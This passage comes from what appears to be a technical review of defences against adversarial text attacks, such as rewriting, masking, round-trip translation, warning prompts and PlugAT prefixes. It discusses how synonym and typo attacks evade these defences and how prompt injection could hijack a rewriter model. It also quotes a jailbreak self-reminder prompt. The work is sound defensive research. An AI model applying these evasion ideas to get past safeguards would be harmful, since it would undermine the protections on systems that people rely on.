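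| None | 91.7% | 91.0% | 92.1% | 88.8% |
| DeepWordBug (characters) | 15.5% | 26.4% | 89.5% | 85.9% |
| TextBugger (characters and words) | 27.4% | 41.9% | 88.8% | 80.1% |
| PWWS (synonyms) | 12.3% | 24.9% | 81.9% | 76.5% |
| TextFooler (synonyms) | 4.7% | 24.2% | 79.1% | 74.0% |

The GPT-4o column shows the pattern that the two example sentences suggest. Compared with clean text, misspellings lowered the defended classifier's accuracy by only about three points, while synonyms lowered it by ten to thirteen. The pattern does not hold on AG News, where the target model was RoBERTa. Accuracy there ranged from 86.3% to 90.3% under the four attacks and was highest against PWWS, a synonym attack. Replacing a few words with synonyms may do little to obscure a news article's topic once a language model has restated the article.

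ATINTER may be much better than the table suggests. Jiang and colleagues appear to have prepared the adversarial texts by attacking the undefended classifier and then given them to GPT-4o to rewrite, so the attacks could not search for wording that would survive the rewriting. Their ATINTER figures are within about two points of those in *Don't Retrain, Just Rewrite*, where the attacks could test wording against the rewriter. If the figures come from that harder kind of test, the two defences faced different attacks. Rewriting by GPT-4o is probably still better, because ATINTER gained so much from larger models, but the table can't show how much better.

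A general-purpose model also has a weakness of its own as a rewriter. Because it follows instructions, an attacker could add a sentence to the input telling it to do something else. Jiang and colleagues' printed prompts also put several inputs into one request, separated by a row of angle brackets, so an input containing the same row could disrupt the division. They do not test either possibility. *Don't Retrain, Just Rewrite* acknowledges that an attacker could target the rewriter itself. It expects this to be difficult because the attacker never sees the rewriter's probabilities, but it does not test such an attack.

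### Translating there and back

Translating text into another language and back can also serve as a defence on its own, without a large language model or training. In *Lost In Translation*, Bhandari and Chen (2023) ran six attacks on a BERT classifier for film reviews, then used Opus-MT models to translate the resulting texts into Spanish, German or French and back. They report that this cut the attacks' performance by 66% on average and call it a cheap and effective defence.

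The 66% overstates what a defender could achieve, because it counts every adversarial text whose label changed back after translation through at least one of the three languages. When the three results differ, a defender can't tell which language worked without already knowing the right label. With a single language, about half of TextFooler's examples still fooled the classifier (50.6% for Spanish, 52.0% for German and 50.8% for French). By the three-language count, TextFooler's examples were the easiest of the six attacks' to undo and BAE's were the hardest. A defender who picks one language can therefore expect to undo half of the examples at best, and probably fewer for most attacks.

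A majority vote over the three languages would be a workable rule, and it succeeds when at least two of them restore the label. Bhandari and Chen plot how often this happens, which is less than 66% of the time, but don't give the exact figure. An attacker can also include the translation step in the search for adversarial text, as Bhandari and Chen went on to do.

Part of the effect may come from rewording in general rather than from translation. If adversarial texts lie close to the boundary between two labels, many would change label after any rewording. One could test this by translating unattacked reviews into another language and back and counting how many change label. Bhandari and Chen do not report this, so their results don't show how much of the 66% comes from undoing the attack and how much from rewording alone.

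### Masking only the suspicious words

A defender can remove the words most likely to come from an attacker instead of rewording the whole text. In *Defensive Dual Masking for Robust Adversarial Defense*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2025) rank the words of each input by how often they occur in the classifier's training data and replace the rarest 20% with a placeholder for a missing word. They target rare words because earlier researchers observed that attacks tend to replace common words with rarer ones. Some defences then use a language model to fill the gaps, but Yang and colleagues keep the placeholders.

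In one example, an attack has changed four words in a film review: "never" to "mever", "Lucille" to "play", "autobiography" to "autobigraphy" and "many" to "much". The defence masks three of the altered words, but misses "autobigraphy" and masks an unaltered "her". It doesn't need to recover "Lucille Ball" from "play Ball", which would be hard for a spelling corrector because "play" is a correctly spelt word. But masking "mever" leaves the text without the word "never", which was part of the reviewer's complaint that the screenwriter never consulted any books about her.

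BERT-type models can process texts with gaps, but they do so better after training on such texts. Yang and colleagues therefore also retrain the classifier on texts with placeholders added at the beginning. Their method changes both the input and the model, so a defender who can't retrain the target model gets only part of the benefit. On SST-2 under the TextFooler attack, accuracy was 4.6% without a defence, 30.4% with the retraining alone, 41.7% with the masking alone and 63.3% with both.

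If the classifier is unmodified, it may be better to replace masked words with a language model's predictions than to leave them masked. On AG News under TextFooler, masking alone gave 46.2%, and filling in the masked words gave 57.5%. On SST-2, masking alone did slightly better than filling in the words, which gave 40.2%. With the retrained classifier, leaving the words masked was clearly better on both datasets.

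Across four attacks, the full method raised average accuracy from 13.0% to 69.1% on SST-2, from 21.6% to 83.8% on AG News, from 8.4% to 80.5% on IMDB and from 15.2% to 62.5% on MR. Under TextFooler, it reached 82.3% on AG News, close to the 81.3% that Yang and colleagues quote for a 2024 method by Moraffah and colleagues, which uses a large language model to remove suspicious changes from the input. On the long IMDB reviews, an older method that repeatedly masks words and predicts them again did better against TextFooler, with 81.5% compared with the full method's 76.3%.

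Ranking words by frequency is a crude way to choose which ones to mask. In the SST-2 texts altered by TextFooler, it masked 2,425 of the 3,510 altered words, but also 1,375 unaltered ones. On IMDB it masked a larger share of the altered words, but more than two thirds of the words it masked were unaltered. The classifier tolerated this because a 200-word film review usually expresses its opinion more than once. Yang and colleagues found that masking 15–30% of the words worked best and that masking more lowered accuracy.

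Using a language model to find words that fit badly raised accuracy on AG News under TextFooler from 82.3% to 88.7%, but the model has to run on every text. Attacks with more natural replacements are harder to catch. Average accuracy over the four datasets was 61.7% against SemAttack, which was limited to five changed words and to replacements close in meaning, compared with 74.0% against the four main attacks.

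As with reformulation, these attacks seem to have searched for word changes without the defence in place. Yang and colleagues compare three ways of finding suspicious words on 16 combinations of dataset and attack, and in 15 of them the number of altered words in the test texts is practically the same for all three. That would be very unlikely if each attack had adapted to the defence. An attacker who knew about the frequency ranking could simply prefer common synonyms.

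### Clean accuracy and cost

Most texts that reach a classifier are ordinary, so a small loss of accuracy on them can outweigh a large gain under attack. The table lists what each defence needs and how it changes clean accuracy.

| Defence | What the target model receives | Training needed | Change in clean accuracy | Work per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoEdIT-XXL with an instruction | Corrected text | None | Not reported | One rewrite by a model with 11 billion parameters |
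| CoEdIT-XXL trained on pairs | Text with restored punctuation | Pairs of attacked and original sentences | Not reported | One rewrite by the same model |
| ATINTER | Text with attacks reversed | TextFooler examples | −0.5 to +0.1 points | 95 milliseconds in total |
| GPT-4o, three versions | Paraphrase, summary and back-translation | None | +0.4 (SST-2), −2.2 (AG News) | Three rewrites and three classifications |
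| GPT-2, three versions | The same | GPT-4o's rewrites of 10,000 sentences | −2.9 (SST-2), −5.8 (AG News) | Three rewrites by a small model and three classifications |
| Round-trip translation | Text translated there and back | None | Not reported | Two translations per language |
| Defensive Dual Masking | Text with 20% of its words masked | Retraining of the classifier | 0 to +0.5 points | A look-up of word frequencies |

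ATINTER's small loss makes sense, because its training included clean texts that it had to return unchanged. Even the rewriter trained on film reviews lowered the AG News classifier's score by only 1.1 points. More surprisingly, a classifier can do just as well after a fifth of the words are removed from every text. Retraining had prepared it for missing words, and the rarest words are often names, which contribute little to sentiment.

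The gain of 0.4 points for GPT-4o on SST-2 is too small to count as an improvement. Jiang and colleagues' percentages are all multiples of 1/277, so they probably tested 277 texts, and the gain is a single text. The loss on AG News is six texts, which could also be chance. But when they ran the same defence on four news classifiers with backdoors, planted by tampering with the training data, accuracy on clean texts fell by 4.3–5.4 points. GPT-4o's rewriting therefore probably lowers a news classifier's accuracy somewhat.

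How much this matters depends on how common attacks are. On AG News under TextFooler, the three versions by GPT-4o raised RoBERTa's accuracy on attacked texts by 69.0 points and lowered its accuracy on clean texts by 2.2. If p is the share of texts that an attacker has altered, the defence improves overall accuracy only when

69.0 × p > 2.2 × (1 − p),

which means when p is above about 3%. If the true loss on clean texts is nearer 5 points, the threshold is about 7%. For the GPT-2 version, which loses 5.8 points and gains 64.6, it is about 8%. Few services face attacks on that scale. The calculation treats all mistakes as equally bad, though, and a defender may well accept several misfiled news articles to stop one fraudulent message.

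ATINTER takes 95 milliseconds, against 22 for SHIELD, a defence that retrains the classifier and adds no rewriter. The delay would hardly bother someone submitting one comment, but a service that filters millions of messages would need several times the computing power. Rewriting with GPT-4o adds a charge for every text. It also sends users' messages to an outside company, unless the defender uses a local imitation such as GPT-2 instead. Jiang and colleagues give no times or prices.

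The loss in translation quality from rewriting ordinary text is unknown. ATINTER, reformulation, round-trip translation as a defence and Defensive Dual Masking have been tested only with classifiers, and Wang and colleagues give no translation scores for unattacked sentences run through CoEdIT-XXL. The loss would be easy to measure by rewriting ordinary sentences that have human reference translations, translating them, and comparing the BLEU scores with those for the untouched sentences.

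## Rewriting defences against transfer-based attacks

Transfer-based attacks should be relatively easy for a rewriter to handle, because the attacker finishes the text on a substitute model and can't search for wording that survives the rewriting. Wang and colleagues put rewriters in front of the targets of three such attacks, CEMA, VDBA and TDOA. Rewriting made all three less successful, but each still worked on some texts. Rewriting also changes some labels and translations when nobody has attacked the text, and none of the three papers reports how often, so it is hard to say how much rewriting helped.

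### Correcting text attacked by CEMA and VDBA

Wang and colleagues tested the corrector CoEdIT-XXL against CEMA on four classifiers (two DistilBERT and two RoBERTa models) and four translators (Opus-MT, T5-small and the commercial systems of Baidu and Alibaba), each with the SST5 and Emotion datasets. Without the corrector, CEMA succeeded on 59.6–80.8% of texts, and the translations' BLEU scores after the attack were 0.14–0.35. They report the results with the corrector in a bar chart without numerical values, and say only that the defence weakens CEMA and that the attack remains significantly effective.

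The corrector's success probably depends on whether CEMA misspelled a word or replaced it. CEMA takes its candidates from three older attacks, HotFlip, FD and TextBugger. Wang and colleagues list HotFlip and FD as changing characters, and TextBugger as changing both characters and words. In their example, "I love you" becomes "I lve you", "I lovz you" and "I like you". A corrector could repair the two misspellings, but "I like you" contains no error to correct.

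In *TextBugger* (2018), which introduced the attack of that name, spelling correction repaired fewer than 10% of the attack's word substitutions, the hardest of its changes to undo. On Perspective, the tool that rates toxic comments, TextBugger still succeeded on 35.6% of texts after spelling correction, compared with 16.5% for DeepWordBug, which changes only characters. Most of the CEMA examples that survived CoEdIT-XXL may therefore contain replaced words. Wang and colleagues don't break down the surviving examples by type of change, which would test this.

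To defend against VDBA, Wang and colleagues used a language model to correct the input, citing their earlier work on punctuation attacks. They tested this only on classifiers. They write that VDBA's success rate, 42.1–52.1% without the defence, "decreases significantly" with it, but that the attack stays partly effective. Here too, a chart shows the results without exact numbers. They mention no statistical test, so "significantly" probably means "by a lot".

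VDBA should be harder than CEMA for a corrector to counter. It uses the same three attacks as CEMA plus BAE and PSO, which both replace whole words, so its examples probably contain fewer spelling mistakes to fix.

### GPT-4o's paraphrases against TDOA

TDOA is the only one of the three attacks with published figures on rewriting defences. It mainly replaces words with synonyms, so there are few misspellings for a spelling corrector to fix. Wang and colleagues instead had GPT-4o paraphrase each text before the target model received it.

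The tests covered five targets, with one adversarial candidate per text. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 chose a single label from the dataset's list, so their results are ordinary attack success rates. The BERT, DistilBERT and RoBERTa models can give a text several of the 28 GoEmotions labels, so their results are label intersection rates, the share of original labels lost. The last column shows the fall in each rate as a percentage of its starting value. For GPT-4o on Emotion, this is (40.8 − 21.4)/40.8, or 48%.

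| Texts | Target | Measure | No defence | Paraphrased | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion | GPT-4o | Label changed | 40.8% | 21.4% | 48% |
| Emotion | GPT-4.1 | Label changed | 50.3% | 36.0% | 28% |
| Emotion | BERT | Original labels lost | 42.3% | 28.1% | 34% |
| Emotion | DistilBERT | Original labels lost | 52.9% | 27.9% | 47% |
| Emotion | RoBERTa | Original labels lost | 41.6% | 23.1% | 44% |
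| SST5 | GPT-4o | Label changed | 32.0% | 26.5% | 17% |
| SST5 | GPT-4.1 | Label changed | 50.8% | 44.3% | 13% |
| SST5 | BERT | Original labels lost | 32.1% | 20.4% | 36% |
| SST5 | DistilBERT | Original labels lost | 46.1% | 32.5% | 30% |
| SST5 | RoBERTa | Original labels lost | 29.3% | 21.8% | 26% |

Paraphrasing helped in all ten cases. Wang and colleagues don't say how many texts they used. If they used the full test sets of about 2,000 texts, as in the CEMA tests, the sampling error on each rate would be about one percentage point, and chance would be unlikely to explain even the smallest drop, 5.5 points.

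These are modest gains for a rewriter as capable as GPT-4o. When Jiang and colleagues used it to defend BERT against TextFooler, accuracy on attacked film reviews rose from 4.7% to 79.1%. Their task was easier in some ways, with two possible labels instead of five or more, and they took a majority vote over three rewrites.

TextFooler's examples also tend to lie just past the target's boundary between two labels. TDOA has no information about that boundary while it edits, so some of its successful examples may lie well past it, where a light rewording wouldn't restore the original label.

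### Why the reductions vary

For the two GPT models, paraphrasing helped much more on Emotion than on SST5. One possible explanation is that four of SST5's five labels differ in strength as well as direction, and many synonyms also differ in strength. In an illustration of the TDOA attack, "hate" becomes "abhor" in a sentence about awful food. A good paraphrase would keep the stronger verb, so it might preserve a change from "negative" to "very negative". On Emotion, both verbs suggest anger, so the difference in strength should matter less.

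That explanation is incomplete, because DistilBERT and RoBERTa show a similar gap. Paraphrasing reduced their losses by 47% and 44% on Emotion but only 30% and 26% on SST5, even though these models assign emotions to both datasets and never use SST5's sentiment labels. Film-review sentences may be harder to paraphrase safely, perhaps because of irony and figurative praise. BERT doesn't fit the pattern, with reductions of 34% on Emotion and 36% on SST5.

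Paraphrasing helped GPT-4.1 less than GPT-4o on both datasets. This may be because GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases, and a model might label its own wording more consistently than another model's. Testing GPT-4.1 on its own paraphrases would have checked this. GPT-4.1's labels might also be less stable than GPT-4o's under any change of wording, which would fit TDOA's higher success against GPT-4.1 without a defence. If so, paraphrasing would also change more of GPT-4.1's labels on unattacked texts.

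### Label changes that the attack did not cause

Suppose a rewriter M turns an ordinary review from "a very good film" into "an excellent film", and the classifier f changes its label from "positive" to "very positive". No attack has taken place, yet the label differs from the original one. The share of ordinary texts on which this happens is the clean change rate:

c = share of unattacked texts x for which f(M(x)) ≠ f(x).

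The researchers can measure c with what they already have, by running the original texts through the rewriter and then the classifier.

In an invented example, an attack changes the label on 400 of 1,000 texts when there is no defence and on 220 when a rewriter is in place. The paper reports that the attack's success rate fell from 40% to 22%, a reduction of 45%. Somebody later rewrites the 1,000 original texts and finds that 120 of their labels change too, so c is 12%. The table shows how the two sets of changes overlap. A label counts as changed if it differs from the label of the original, unrewritten text.

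| | Original text rewritten: same label | Original text rewritten: label changes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacked text rewritten: same label | 760 | 20 | 780 |
| Attacked text rewritten: label changes | 120 | 100 | 220 |
| Total | 880 | 120 | 1,000 |

For 100 of the 220 apparent successes, the label would have changed without an attack. Under the defence, the attack raises the share of changed labels by 10 points, from 12% to 22%. Without the defence, it raises the share from zero to 40%. The rewriter therefore removes three quarters of the attack's effect, far more than the reported 45%. It also changes the label on 12% of ordinary texts, a serious drawback that the paper's figures don't show.

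The result also depends on which two outputs the researchers compare. All three papers count a success when the attacked text and the original get different labels. With a rewriter in place, that could mean either of two conditions:

f(M(x′)) ≠ f(x) or f(M(x′)) ≠ f(M(x)).

The first condition compares the rewritten attack's label with the original label, as in the table. The second compares the labels of both texts after rewriting. If the two rewrites received the same new label in all 100 overlapping cases, only the 120 and the 20 would count under the second condition, and the success rate would be 14% instead of 22%. Wang and colleagues don't specify which condition they used for TDOA, and the papers on CEMA and VDBA don't either.

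Even the second condition needs a control, because a language model can paraphrase the same sentence differently each time. Rewriting each original text twice and counting how often the labels of the two rewrites differ would show how much of the result comes from this variation.

The published tests of rewriting against TDOA allow one candidate per text, and allowing more would make the problem worse. If rewriting changed the label on 10% of ordinary texts, the chance of at least one changed label in five independent harmless submissions would be 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. Real attempts would not be fully independent, so the figure would be lower, but it could still be well above 10%.

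### How large the clean change rate might be

The TDOA results only loosely limit c. Rewriting an attacked text is presumably at least as likely to produce a changed label as rewriting the original. If so, and if Wang and colleagues used the first condition, c for GPT-4o on Emotion is between zero and the remaining success rate of 21.4%. Paraphrasing would then have removed between 48% of the attack's effect, if c is zero, and all of it, if c is 21.4%.

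The control test for CEMA gives a rough idea of how often paraphrasing alone might change a label. Wang and colleagues deleted random letters, which changed GPT-4o's label on 14.2% of Emotion messages and 15.3% of SST5 sentences. Paraphrasing changes more of the wording but leaves no misspellings, so its effect could be larger or smaller. If it were the same, the attack would account for only about 7 of the 21.4 points that remained on Emotion and 11 of the 26.5 on SST5.

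The results for the smaller classifiers suggest that the clean change rate on Emotion may be sizeable. Without a defence, TDOA changed 42.3% of BERT's labels and 52.9% of DistilBERT's, but after paraphrasing the figures were almost the same, at 28.1% and 27.9%. They would converge like this if the paraphrasing itself caused most of the remaining changes. The evidence is weak, however, because on SST5 DistilBERT's figure remained well above BERT's after paraphrasing, at 32.5% compared with 20.4%.

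Jiang and colleagues do report clean accuracy, which partly substitutes for the missing control. It shows how much harm an attack still does once the defence is in place. On SST-2, TextFooler still lowered accuracy by 13 points when GPT-4o rewrote the inputs.

But a stable accuracy doesn't mean stable labels. On SST-2, BERT's accuracy was 91.7% without rewriting and 92.1% with it, which corresponds to 23 and 22 errors if the test had 277 sentences. Those could be 22 of the same errors, with one corrected. They could also be entirely different errors, with 23 labels corrected and 22 spoiled. With two possible labels and error rates e₁ before rewriting and e₂ after it, the clean change rate must satisfy

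|e₁ − e₂| ≤ c ≤ e₁ + e₂.

Here that means between 1 and 45 labels could have changed, or 0.4% to 16% of the sentences. For the smaller GPT-2 rewriters, whose accuracy of 88.8% corresponds to 31 errors, between 8 and 54 labels could have changed, or 3% to 19%.

*Robustifying Language Models with Test-Time Adaptation* (2023) reports how a more cautious defence, Mask-Defense, performs on unattacked sentences. Mask-Defense replaces a preset number of words to which a language model assigns low probability in context. Its success rate on unattacked sentences was almost perfect, which suggests that small repairs can leave nearly all of their labels unchanged. A full paraphrase can change any number of words, so it could change the labels of unattacked sentences much more often.

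### Why BLEU makes the problem worse

A classifier often gives the same label to two differently worded sentences. A translator should give them different translations, and BLEU penalises the difference.

Suppose a translator turns "The film was very long and I got bored" into "Le film était très long et je me suis ennuyé". A rewriter instructed to be concise changes the source to "The film was very long and boring", and the translator produces "Le film était très long et ennuyeux". Both translations are good. With the first as the reference, the second shares 6 of its 7 single words, 5 of 6 two-word sequences, 4 of 5 three-word sequences and 3 of 4 four-word sequences, and their geometric mean is 0.81. BLEU multiplies this by a penalty of 0.65 because the second translation has seven words and the reference has ten. Rewriting has therefore lowered the score from 1 to 0.53, even though the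 source was not attacked.

This is close to the situation in the CEMA tests if Wang and colleagues used each system's own translation of the original sentence as the reference, which seems likely. The score without an attack or a rewriter would then be 1 by definition, and rewording by CoEdIT-XXL could only lower it. A BLEU of 0.5 with the corrector in place could mean that half the damage from the attack remains, or that the corrector undid the attack completely and then reworded the sentence.

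Human references reduce this problem but don't remove it. The best evidence comes from a study of rewriting without any attacks. *Automatic Input Rewriting Improves Translation with Large Language Models* (Ki and Carpuat, 2025) compared 21 ways of rewriting English sentences before Tower-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter language model, translated them. Instead of BLEU, the study used xCOMET, a neural network that scores translations against the source, with or without a human reference. Higher scores are better. The table compares a dedicated paraphrasing model, DIPPER, with simplification by Tower-Instruct.

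| Translation into | Score | Original source | Paraphrased | Simplified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | With reference | 0.898 | 0.838 | 0.907 |
| German | Without reference | 0.893 | 0.904 | 0.915 |
| Russian | With reference | 0.868 | 0.821 | 0.891 |
| Russian | Without reference | 0.872 | 0.904 | 0.921 |
| Chinese | With reference | 0.794 | 0.722 | 0.802 |
| Chinese | Without reference | 0.786 | 0.813 | 0.821 |

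Paraphrasing improved every reference-free score but lowered every reference-based one. Reference-free scores compare the translation with the rewritten source, so they can't detect meaning lost in the rewriting. Reference-based scores can, but as Ki and Carpuat point out, they may also favour the original wording. BLEU requires exact matches, so it probably penalises rewording more than xCOMET does.

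The gains from simplification show that rewriting doesn't have to harm translation. Ki and Carpuat also tried CoEdIT-XL, a smaller relative of the corrector used against CEMA, with instructions to fix the grammar or to make the text more coherent, easier to understand or more formal. Its edits made the text easier to translate but, unlike simplification, did not improve overall quality.

Some of the lost score reflects a real loss of meaning. Three people each judged 30 simplified sentences against the originals. The simplified version captured the meaning fully in 55 of the 90 judgements, mostly in 27, and only partly or not at all in the other eight (9%). These results are for the best of the general rewriting methods, applied to ordinary text.

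### What a test on translators would need

A fair test of a rewriter in front of a translator needs four scores, all against human references. These are invented BLEU scores:

| | No rewriting | With rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| Original sentences | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| Attacked sentences | 0.20 | 0.28 |

The attack lowers the score by 0.20 without the rewriter and by 0.05 with it, so the rewriter removes three quarters of the damage. The rewriter also lowers the score on ordinary sentences by 0.07. The chart for CEMA shows only the bottom row, where the score rises from 0.20 to 0.28.

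There is very little published evidence on translators. Wang and colleagues put a rewriter in front of a translator only in CEMA's eight settings. In the TDOA tests, they attacked the Google, Baidu and Alibaba translators using Opus100, which has human references, but tested no defence on them. Adding a rewriter to that experiment would give all four scores.

Such a test could also include a way to limit the harm rewriting does to ordinary sentences. Ki and Carpuat translated both the original and the rewritten sentence, then kept the rewrite only if xCOMET, used without a reference translation, scored its translation higher. When translations were scored against a reference, this method did better than rewriting every sentence, reaching 0.922 for German compared with 0.907 for simplification alone. They did not try it on attacked text. It might work well against typos that visibly spoil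 a translation, but an attack that replaces "good" with "adequate" can leave a fluent sentence with an accurate translation, which would give xCOMET no basis for scoring the rewrite's translation higher.

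## Warnings and trained prefixes placed before the text

A defender can also leave the text alone and add something in front of it or around it. With x for the text and w for the addition, the model f receives both, and the output is

f(w, x).

The addition w, which can be a written warning or a trained prefix, leaves every word of x unchanged. A translator therefore still receives the complete source sentence, and a classifier still receives every "not" and "barely". But the attacker's words also stay in the text, so the defence works only if w changes how the model processes them.

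### A reminder designed for another problem

The warning that Wang and colleagues tried against TDOA comes from research on jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a language model to do things its developers trained it to refuse. In *Defending ChatGPT against jailbreak attack via self-reminders*, Xie, Yi and colleagues (2023) put each user's message between two instructions, a method they call a self-reminder. The first instruction begins, "You should be a responsible ChatGPT and should not generate harmful or misleading content!" The second repeats this in almost the same words.

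Xie and colleagues tested the reminder on 580 messages, made by combining 58 published jailbreak prompts with ten harmful requests. It cut the jailbreaks' success rate from 67.2% to 19.3% on GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT, from 20.0% to 4.7% on GPT-4, and from 14.2% to 5.0% on Llama-2. On Vicuna, whose training put no emphasis on human values, the rate fell only from 86.7% to 69.6%. They conclude that a reminder helps only if the model has already learned the relevant values in training.

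Developers train language models extensively to refuse harmful requests, and a reminder can reinforce that training. Models get no comparable training in correctly labeling texts with swapped synonyms, which is one reason to doubt that reminders will also work against misclassification.

A jailbreak also has to state the harmful request somewhere. Xie and colleagues found that the reminder worked better against openly harmful requests than against requests to write misinformation, and suggest that words such as "blackmail" make the openly harmful ones easier to detect. A synonym attack contains no such word. If it changes "hate" to "abhor", a general warning doesn't indicate which word is new or what it replaced.

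Refusing is the right response to a jailbreak, but a classifier has to choose a label. If a language model answered that the text looked altered, its answer would differ from the original label, and TDOA's success condition, read literally, would count the attack as successful.

A warning might still help indirectly, by making the model's label depend more on the whole text and less on one or two striking words. It might also prompt the model to work out the intended word when one is misspelled. A BERT-type classifier wouldn't benefit in either way because it doesn't follow instructions. It would treat the warning as more text to classify, and words like "harmful" and "misleading" could push a film review towards "negative". An ordinary translation system would translate the warning along with the sentence.

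### The warning against TDOA

Wang and colleagues warned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 that each text might be adversarial, using prompts placed before and after the text. The attacker had one try per text. The table gives the attack success rates.

| Texts | Target | No defence | With the warning | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion | GPT-4o | 40.8% | 34.0% | 17% |
| Emotion | GPT-4.1 | 50.3% | 45.6% | 9% |
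| SST5 | GPT-4o | 32.0% | 28.5% | 11% |
| SST5 | GPT-4.1 | 50.8% | 46.6% | 8% |

The warning lowered the success rate by 3.5 to 6.8 points. Paraphrasing lowered it more in all four cases. The warning was about a third as effective as paraphrasing on Emotion and about two thirds as effective on SST5. As with paraphrasing, chance is unlikely to explain the drops if the tests used the full datasets. If they used only a few hundred texts, chance could explain most of the drops individually, although the rate fell in all four cases.

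It is also unclear whether the warning made the labels more accurate. Suppose it makes GPT-4o label more SST5 sentences "neutral". A positive review and its attacked version might then both get "neutral". If the researchers gave the warning with both versions, they would record a failed attack, even though both labels are wrong.

Xie and colleagues saw something similar with their own reminder, which lowered GPT-3.5's accuracy on ordinary MNLI texts from 72.9% to 69.0%. "Neutral" is one of MNLI's three possible answers, and they suggest that accuracy fell because the model gave more cautious, neutral answers. A shift toward neutral answers can't fully explain the TDOA results, because Emotion has no neutral label and the warning worked at least as well there. Accuracy with the warning on both attacked and unattacked texts would settle the matter, but Wang and colleagues report neither.

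If they gave the warning only with the attacked texts, the figures would instead understate how much the warning helped. As with rewriting, the figures would include label changes that the attack did not cause.

On most other tasks, the jailbreak reminder did little harm. GPT-3.5's accuracy on SST-2 was 92.8% without it and 92.9% with it. On English–German translation, BLEU was 0.377 without it and 0.380 with it. The texts were not attacked and the reminder had a different purpose, but these results suggest that adding a few sentences around a text doesn't necessarily make its translation worse, which is an advantage over rewriting. Wang and colleagues tried the warning only on classification, so the TDOA results don't show whether it would protect a translation.

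### What the wording might contribute

Wang and colleagues don't give the wording of their warning, and wording matters. In the jailbreak tests, placing instructions both before and after the message worked better than placing one on either side, and a single instruction worked better before the message than after it. Xie and colleagues also tried different tones, and praising the model for being responsible worked slightly better than reminding or warning it. They then had GPT-4 repeatedly revise the reminders using results on a separate set of jailbreaks, and the resulting version was very effective.

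A defender could optimise a warning against adversarial texts in the same way, using attacked texts with known labels. The four TDOA results may therefore understate what a well-chosen warning can do. They may also have little to do with warning the model of an attack. Xie and colleagues noticed that GPT-3.5 gave more reasoning for its answers when it was given the reminder and could choose its answer format. An easy control would be an instruction of the same length that only asks the model to read carefully, which might work just as well.

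*Robustness of Prompting* (2025) proposes a two-step method for questions that a language model has to reason about. The method first corrects errors in the question, then uses the corrected question to generate a prompt that guides the model's reasoning. Unlike a fixed warning, this prompt can be tailored to the particular text. But the first step is a rewriting defence, so it has the same difficulty with synonyms, and if the correction is wrong, the guidance will be based on the wrong question. The paper describes prompting strategies for altered text as little explored.

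A prompt that stops one kind of attack may not stop another. *DecisionRobust* (2026), a benchmark that tests decision models with altered texts, altered images and malicious instructions hidden in the input, found that robustness varied across tasks and types of attack. It did not test the self-reminder, but its results are another reason for caution about using a jailbreak defence against misclassification. It also found that many apparently successful attacks were invalid once the researchers checked whether the original label still applied. The published TDOA tests do not include this check, so some of the attacks that succeeded despite the warning may be texts whose correct label had changed.

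### How a trained prefix enters the model

Written instructions don't work on BERT, but a defender who can access its inner layers can add vectors instead of words. BERT splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each one into a vector of 768 numbers. These vectors pass through 12 layers, each of which recomputes every token's vector using information from all the other tokens. The label comes from the last layer's output.

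A trained prefix is a set of extra vectors placed before the text's tokens. These vectors don't stand for words, but each layer uses them when it updates the vectors of the real tokens, so they can change the predicted label while the model's weights stay the same.

Zheng, Bao and colleagues (2022), in *PlugAT*, use two kinds of vector. Five of them enter once, before the first layer, and every layer then recomputes them as it would an ordinary token. Another 35 enter separately at each layer. With Z for the vectors of the text and the first five additions, and A for the 35 others, layer l computes

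Zₗ = Layerₗ(Aₗ₋₁ ; Zₗ₋₁),

where the semicolon means that A goes in front of Z. The model discards whatever the layer outputs at the 35 positions, and the next layer gets a new set of 35.

Training adjusts 9.9 million parameters, equal to 9.1% of BERT's 109 million. The vectors themselves contain only about 320,000 numbers (35 vectors of 768 numbers at each of 12 layers). Most of the 9.9 million parameters belong to a small network that generates the vectors. Zheng and colleagues use this network because the vectors are hard to train directly. After training, the defender can store the vectors and discard the network.

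The training method is a form of adversarial training that updates only the prefix. For each training text, it looks for a small shift in the tokens' vectors that increases the classifier's error, then adjusts the prefix to reduce the error on the shifted vectors. These vectors need not correspond to real words.

Learning to handle shifted texts can make the classifier worse on the originals. PlugAT therefore compares the gradient g for the original text with the gradient g′ for the shifted one. If

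g · g′ < 0,

a step that reduces the error on the shifted text will tend to increase it on the original, so the method returns to the previous shift. With invented gradients of two numbers, (2, 1) and (1, −1) give 2 − 1 = 1, and the shift is acceptable. For (2, 1) and (1, −3), the result is 2 − 3 = −1, and the method rejects the shift. To save time, it makes this comparison with only the parameters of the last layer.

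### What PlugAT achieves

Zheng and colleagues compared PlugAT with methods that train all of BERT's weights. PGD searches for a harmful shift in several steps, FreeLB does the same with less computation, and InfoBERT adds constraints from information theory. The table gives clean accuracy and accuracy under attack by TextFooler.

| Training | SST-2, clean | SST-2, attacked | IMDB, clean | IMDB, attacked |
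|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.5% | 4.9% | 94.2% | 12.2% |
| PGD | 92.9% | 16.5% | 94.6% | 34.5% |
| FreeLB | 93.1% | 14.4% | 94.7% | 27.2% |
| InfoBERT | 92.1% | 18.3% | 95.2% | 32.4% |
| PlugAT | 92.6% | 20.8% | 93.9% | 36.1% |

PlugAT also did best on both datasets against BERT-Attack, which uses a language model to choose replacement words, scoring 15.6% on SST-2 and 32.8% on IMDB. Against TextBugger it did best on IMDB, but on SST-2 its 41.8% was slightly below PGD's 43.4%. Some of its leads are small enough to be due to chance, such as its 1.6-point lead over PGD under TextFooler on IMDB, where the attack scores were measured on 1,000 reviews.

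PlugAT has a clearer advantage in training time, taking about half as long as FreeLB and about two thirds as long as TAVAT, another efficient method. A company could also add the prefix to a classifier already in use, and remove it again, without changing the classifier's weights.

The protection is weak. The defended classifier still mislabeled almost four fifths of SST-2 sentences under attack by TextFooler. ATINTER, the rewriter trained on TextFooler's examples, gave about the same protection on that dataset. In both tests, the attack queried the defended classifier.

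Nearly all of the protection depends on the 35 vectors at each layer. Under TextFooler, accuracy on SST-2 was 20.8% with the full method and 4.9% with no defense. It fell to 6.3% without the 35 vectors and to 16.7% without the five at the start. Removing the 35 also removes almost all the trainable parameters, so this comparison doesn't show that vectors work better at every layer than at the start. Turning off the gradient check had little effect, lowering clean accuracy from 92.6% to 91.5% and raising accuracy under attack from 20.8% to 21.5%.

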